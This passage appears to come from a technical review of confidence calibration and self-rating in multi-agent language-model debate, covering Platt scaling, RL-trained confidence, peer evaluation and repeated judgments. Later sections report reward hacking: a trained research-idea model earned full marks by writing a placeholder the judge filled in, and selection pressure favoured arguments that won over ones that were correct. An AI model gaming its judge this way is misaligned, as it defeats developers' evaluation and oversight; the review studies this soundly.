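| MMLU, none | 60.8% (129 of 212) | 27.3% (27 of 99) | 80.1% |
| MMLU, Platt | 66.8% (263 of 394) | 57.5% (100 of 174) | 83.5% |
| MMLU, temperature | 68.3% (231 of 338) | 58.5% (86 of 147) | 83.3% |
| BBH, Platt | 61.4% (316 of 515) | 51.4% (111 of 216) | 77.7% |
| BBH, temperature | 64.8% (324 of 500) | 55.0% (120 of 218) | 78.0% |
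| BBH, histogram binning | 55.2% (280 of 507) | 48.8% (81 of 166) | 75.3% |

The opening win rate on MMLU rose by 6 points with Platt scaling, which could be due to chance, but the true improvement may be larger because these win rates leave out ties. If the unscaled run had the same 394 disputes, 182 of them were ties, and counting each tie as half a win gives an unscaled win rate of (129 + 91)/394 = 55.8%. Most of those ties disappeared after Platt scaling, which suggests that each model had its own curve, since a shared curve would give tied models the same new score. Rescaling can therefore change which of two models scores higher, even when it keeps each model's own answers in the same order.

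On BBH, histogram binning had the lowest win rate. Even in disputes where GPT-4o-mini was right and Phi-4 was wrong, GPT-4o-mini's average score was well below Phi-4's, and Lin and Hooi suspect that binning had scaled the scores down too far. They give no unscaled win rate for BBH, but final accuracy without rescaling was 77.8%, so binning appears to have lowered final accuracy by about 2.5 points. (For temperature scaling, they report an opening win rate of 65.8%, but their counts give 64.8%.)

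ConfMAD also has a version that uses the models' stated confidence, which is closer to a self-rating. Averaged over two pairs of models and four tests, sharing raw stated confidence raised accuracy by 2.4 points over debate without it. Rescaling the scores with Platt scaling added another 1.2 points, while histogram binning lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Part of the 2.4-point gain may come from how the system settled final disagreements, since it took the more confident model's answer when it had confidence scores and chose at random when it didn't.

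Lin and Hooi fitted their curves only to opening answers but applied them throughout the debate. Pitre and colleagues found that agents' confidence rises as they deliberate, and rises more when they are wrong. A curve fitted to opening answers may therefore overstate how likely later answers are to be correct.

Rescaling would probably help PROClaim less. When models choose their own answers, one with a better record deserves more trust, but PROClaim's debaters swap sides, so neither can have a better record than the other. Rescaling could still correct for one debater rating itself more generously.

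### Training models to report confidence

Training can change which answers get high confidence, so it could in principle improve discrimination as well as calibration. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained small models by reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a higher reward more likely. Five copies of one model debated a question for five rounds, each giving an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward for confidence was

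r_conf = (λ / R_max) · [z · log w + (1 − z) · log(1 − w)]

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, w is the confidence converted to a number between 0 and 1, and λ and R_max are constants. This reward is highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance, leaving out the constants, the expected rewards for reporting 0.9 and 0.6 are

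0.6 · log 0.9 + 0.4 · log 0.1 = −0.98

0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.4 · log 0.4 = −0.67

so exaggerating is costly. The full reward also pays for being right:

r_total = λ₁ · z + λ₂ · r_conf

During training, the models revised their answers after seeing the other copies' answers and confidence. They could therefore learn when to adopt a more confident copy's answer and when to ignore it.

The trained debate beat a majority vote of untrained copies by an average of about 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B across six benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came on the two benchmarks not used in training. Llama rose from 29.0% to 35.2% on GPQA, and Qwen rose from 88.0% to 91.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

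Some of that improvement could come from learning to combine answers, whether or not confidence is used. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a control without a reward for confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence version averaged 2.0 points higher for Qwen and 0.9 higher for Llama. These comparisons measure the team's accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

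The paper also has a mathematical argument for sharing confidence. In its simplified model of debate, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. Suppose an agent has a count of 2 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, then receives one argument for each. If each argument adds 1, the belief in the right answer stays at 0.5. If each argument instead adds its confidence, 0.8 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one, the belief rises to 2.8/5.2 = 0.54. With the two confidences swapped, it falls to 0.46.

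Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer tends to grow over the debate if confident answers are more often right. This explains why informative confidence would help, but the proof assumes a link between confidence and correctness that the studies of debating models found to be weak.

The same reward could train PROClaim's self-ratings, but it would change what they mean. A debater would have to learn to give a coherent argument a low logic rating whenever it was defending a false claim. The logic rating would then be a statement of the debater's confidence in its claim, which might be more useful to the system than a rating of logic.

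### Handing the rating to another model

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, compared self-evaluation with two alternatives. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters debated, but each read only the answers of agents that the system expected to help it. The researchers' own method calculates a weight for how much one agent should listen to another:

weight = credibility × reliability × difference of views / self-orientation

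Credibility depends on the speaking model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Reliability is the speaker's own average confidence, after rescaling. The last two terms give more weight to speakers whose answers have differed from the listener's and who have taken part in more exchanges. Each agent then reads only the speakers whose weight is at least average.

| How the system chose whom to read | Average score on eight test sets |
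|---|---|
| Sparse debate with no evaluation | 62.72 |
| Self-evaluation | 62.13 |
| Evaluation by the other agents | 66.71 |
| Credibility and reliability only | 66.69 |
| Full formula | 69.41 |

Self-evaluation did no better than no evaluation, while evaluation by other agents added 4 points. Similarly, Bao and colleagues found that criticism from other copies of a model helped more than self-criticism. However, the scores measure the team's task performance, not how often each evaluation favoured the agent with the right answer.

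The fourth row is harder to interpret. Its method multiplies self-reported confidence by a credibility term that changes by less than 1% when model size goes from 7 to 9 billion parameters, yet it scored 4.6 points higher than self-evaluation. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues cap rescaled confidence at 0.8, so the agents will often tie. A tiny difference in credibility then decides which agents fall below the average and go unread. If so, the improvement came from a fixed preference for certain models, and the self-ratings contributed little.

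### Checking the answer against the evidence again

A self-rating also doesn't improve with evidence that the rater can't see. In *SELENE*, Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a judge score each answer three times, with the evidence reworded or partly left out each time. An answer that the evidence really supports should keep a high score, but one that depends on a particular phrase may not.

In their example, the question is whether Galileo invented the telescope. The answer "yes" scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 on the three versions of the evidence, while "no, he improved a Dutch design" scores 0.88, 0.91 and 0.90. The formula is supposed to give less weight to unstable scores:

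S_i = Σ_k s_i^(k) · e^(−Var_i) / Σ_k e^(−Var_i)

But the variance of an answer's scores is the same for all three judgments, so the exponential terms cancel and the formula, as printed, is a plain average. The correct answer still wins the example, by 0.90 to 0.63, but only because its average is higher.

The complete system was right on 84.9% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions and 75.5% of CosmosQA's common-sense questions. An earlier debate system with a single judgment scored 83.8% and 74.3%. The improvement was larger on questions that needed more than two rounds, at 4.9 points on BoolQ and 5.7 on CosmosQA. Averaging several judgments reduces random error even when the evidence stays the same, so we can't tell from these figures how much changing the evidence helped.

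SELENE also uses stated confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. It skips the debate if the agents reason alike and their stated confidence is close to the confidence implied by their word probabilities. This happened on 58% of BoolQ questions and cut computation by more than half. But the skipped questions don't seem to have been easier than the others. Full debate was right on 83.6% of them, if that figure covers the same questions, and on 83.8% of the whole set. On CosmosQA the figures were 74.8% and 74.3%. So agreement and well-matched confidence were not much of a sign here that an answer was right.

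PROClaim could use the repeated judgments to test its self-audit, which omits the abstracts. The model could rate an argument's logic with the abstracts supplied, then again with one that the argument depends on removed. If the rating stayed the same, it would not be measuring support from that abstract. A stable rating wouldn't prove an argument correct, though, since a model can misread every version of an abstract in the same way.

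### What each repair needs

The accuracy gains below have different baselines, so they don't rank the methods.

| Repair | What it needs | Gain in accuracy or score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table (Chen and colleagues) | A choice of weights | 1.9 points over a majority vote |
| Platt scaling of stated confidence (Lin and Hooi) | Labelled answers for each model | 1.2 points over raw confidence |
| Trained confidence (Zhu and colleagues) | Labelled answers and a model open to training | 0.9 to 2.0 points over the control |
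| Evaluation by other agents (Sun and colleagues) | Other models | 4.0 points over no evaluation |
| Repeated judgments (Verma and colleagues) | A judge and checkable evidence | 1.1 to 1.2 points for the whole system |

Labelled answers are expensive in areas such as medicine, where someone has to establish the right answer first. They also need to come from questions similar to those the system will be asked. Lin and Hooi took their labelled answers from the same datasets as the test questions, and leave open whether a curve fitted on one dataset works on another.

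Having a second model rate the debater avoids the need for labels, but that model may share the debater's mistakes. This would still be the easiest fix to try in PROClaim, because the Critic already rates both sides on logic and rebuttal. Chowdhury and colleagues could replace the winner's self-rating with the Critic's scores in the confidence adjustment and compare the two versions on debates they have already run.

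Checkable evidence is the most direct remedy for a fluent but unsupported argument. It works best when a source can settle the question and less well when studies conflict.

### Selecting debaters that win

Any of these scores may become less trustworthy once developers use it to choose or train a debater, because they will then favor arguments that exploit the rater's weaknesses as well as arguments that are right. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, using a judge's verdicts instead of self-ratings.

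Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each was correct. The researchers then simulated drawing n solutions at random, with replacement, and keeping the one the judge liked best. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, its chance of selection is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Raising n therefore selects more strongly for winning without retraining the model.

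On ten programming problems, more pressure raised the win rate but lowered the share of selected solutions that were correct. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Whether win rate tracked correctness depended on how well the judge could tell good solutions from bad ones in that subject.

Adding an opponent that had to attack each solution removed the harmful effect on the programming problems, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but on formal mathematical proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate. Selecting the most damaging attacks, or the most successful replies, made no clear difference overall. The main experiment had only 28 problems, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong, though a random selection of 30 showed similar trends.

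One of the published attacks shows that winning and reasoning well don't always go together. The problem was about a random walk that must visit every point of a branching network, and the proposed formula was wrong. A weak attack tested a small case, two points joined to a centre, and got 6, which matched the formula. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger attack got 4 for the same case, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

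The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first point, one to return and three more on average to reach the other. The winning attack was therefore right that the formula failed, but its arithmetic was wrong. A careful rebuttal rating would have been lower because of this error, even though the attack led the judge to the right verdict.

PROClaim hides its scoring rules from the debaters and doesn't train them on their self-ratings. Training on self-ratings would be riskier than training on a judge's verdict because the debater writes both the argument and the score, so it could earn the highest reward by giving itself 1 for everything. Choosing prompts because they produce high self-ratings would create a milder form of the same problem.

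### Training for novelty

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, ran into this problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. They tried more than fifty prompts for the judge that awarded the reward. The model learned to write ideas that were very long, vague, or highly specific but irrelevant.

It also learned to get full marks by writing a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." in place of an idea. The judge had the research question and the abstract of a real paper on it, and had to decide whether the two ideas matched. While reasoning, the judge filled in the missing idea itself and compared that with the abstract.

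The researchers had doubts about rating novelty directly, since language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. One of their judges simulated a conference reviewer assessing novelty in stages. On 177 ideas labelled by seven experts, 90% of the ideas this judge accepted were good, but its design created new ways to manipulate the novelty judgment. In the final judge, two models debated whether an idea matched the method in the real paper, and a third model decided. This judge accepted no bad ideas, but it recognised only 30% of the good ones.

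That perfect record is based on only about 17 accepted ideas, since the published rates imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were good and that the judge accepted about 17. Even if 16% of the ideas it accepts were bad, a sample of 17 would contain no bad ones about 5% of the time. Salimi and colleagues also refined their judges on the same 177 ideas, so the result may be somewhat better than it would be on new ones.

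On 30 open research questions, experts rated the trained model's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty on average, compared with 2.83 for the original model's, while feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. The trained model's own judgment contributed a little to the novelty gain, because it wrote ten ideas and submitted the one it considered most novel. On three other sets of questions, that choice raised another model's novelty ratings by 0.14, 0.05 and 0.00 points.

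The experts and the rating model disagreed about the novelty of two competing systems, GPT Researcher and ResearchAgent. The rating model gave them 4.10 and 4.12 on one set of questions, above the original Qwen model's 3.77. On the 30 open questions, the experts gave them 2.47 and 2.46, below the original model's 2.83. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but a developer who relied on the automatic ratings could have chosen a system that experts rated less novel.
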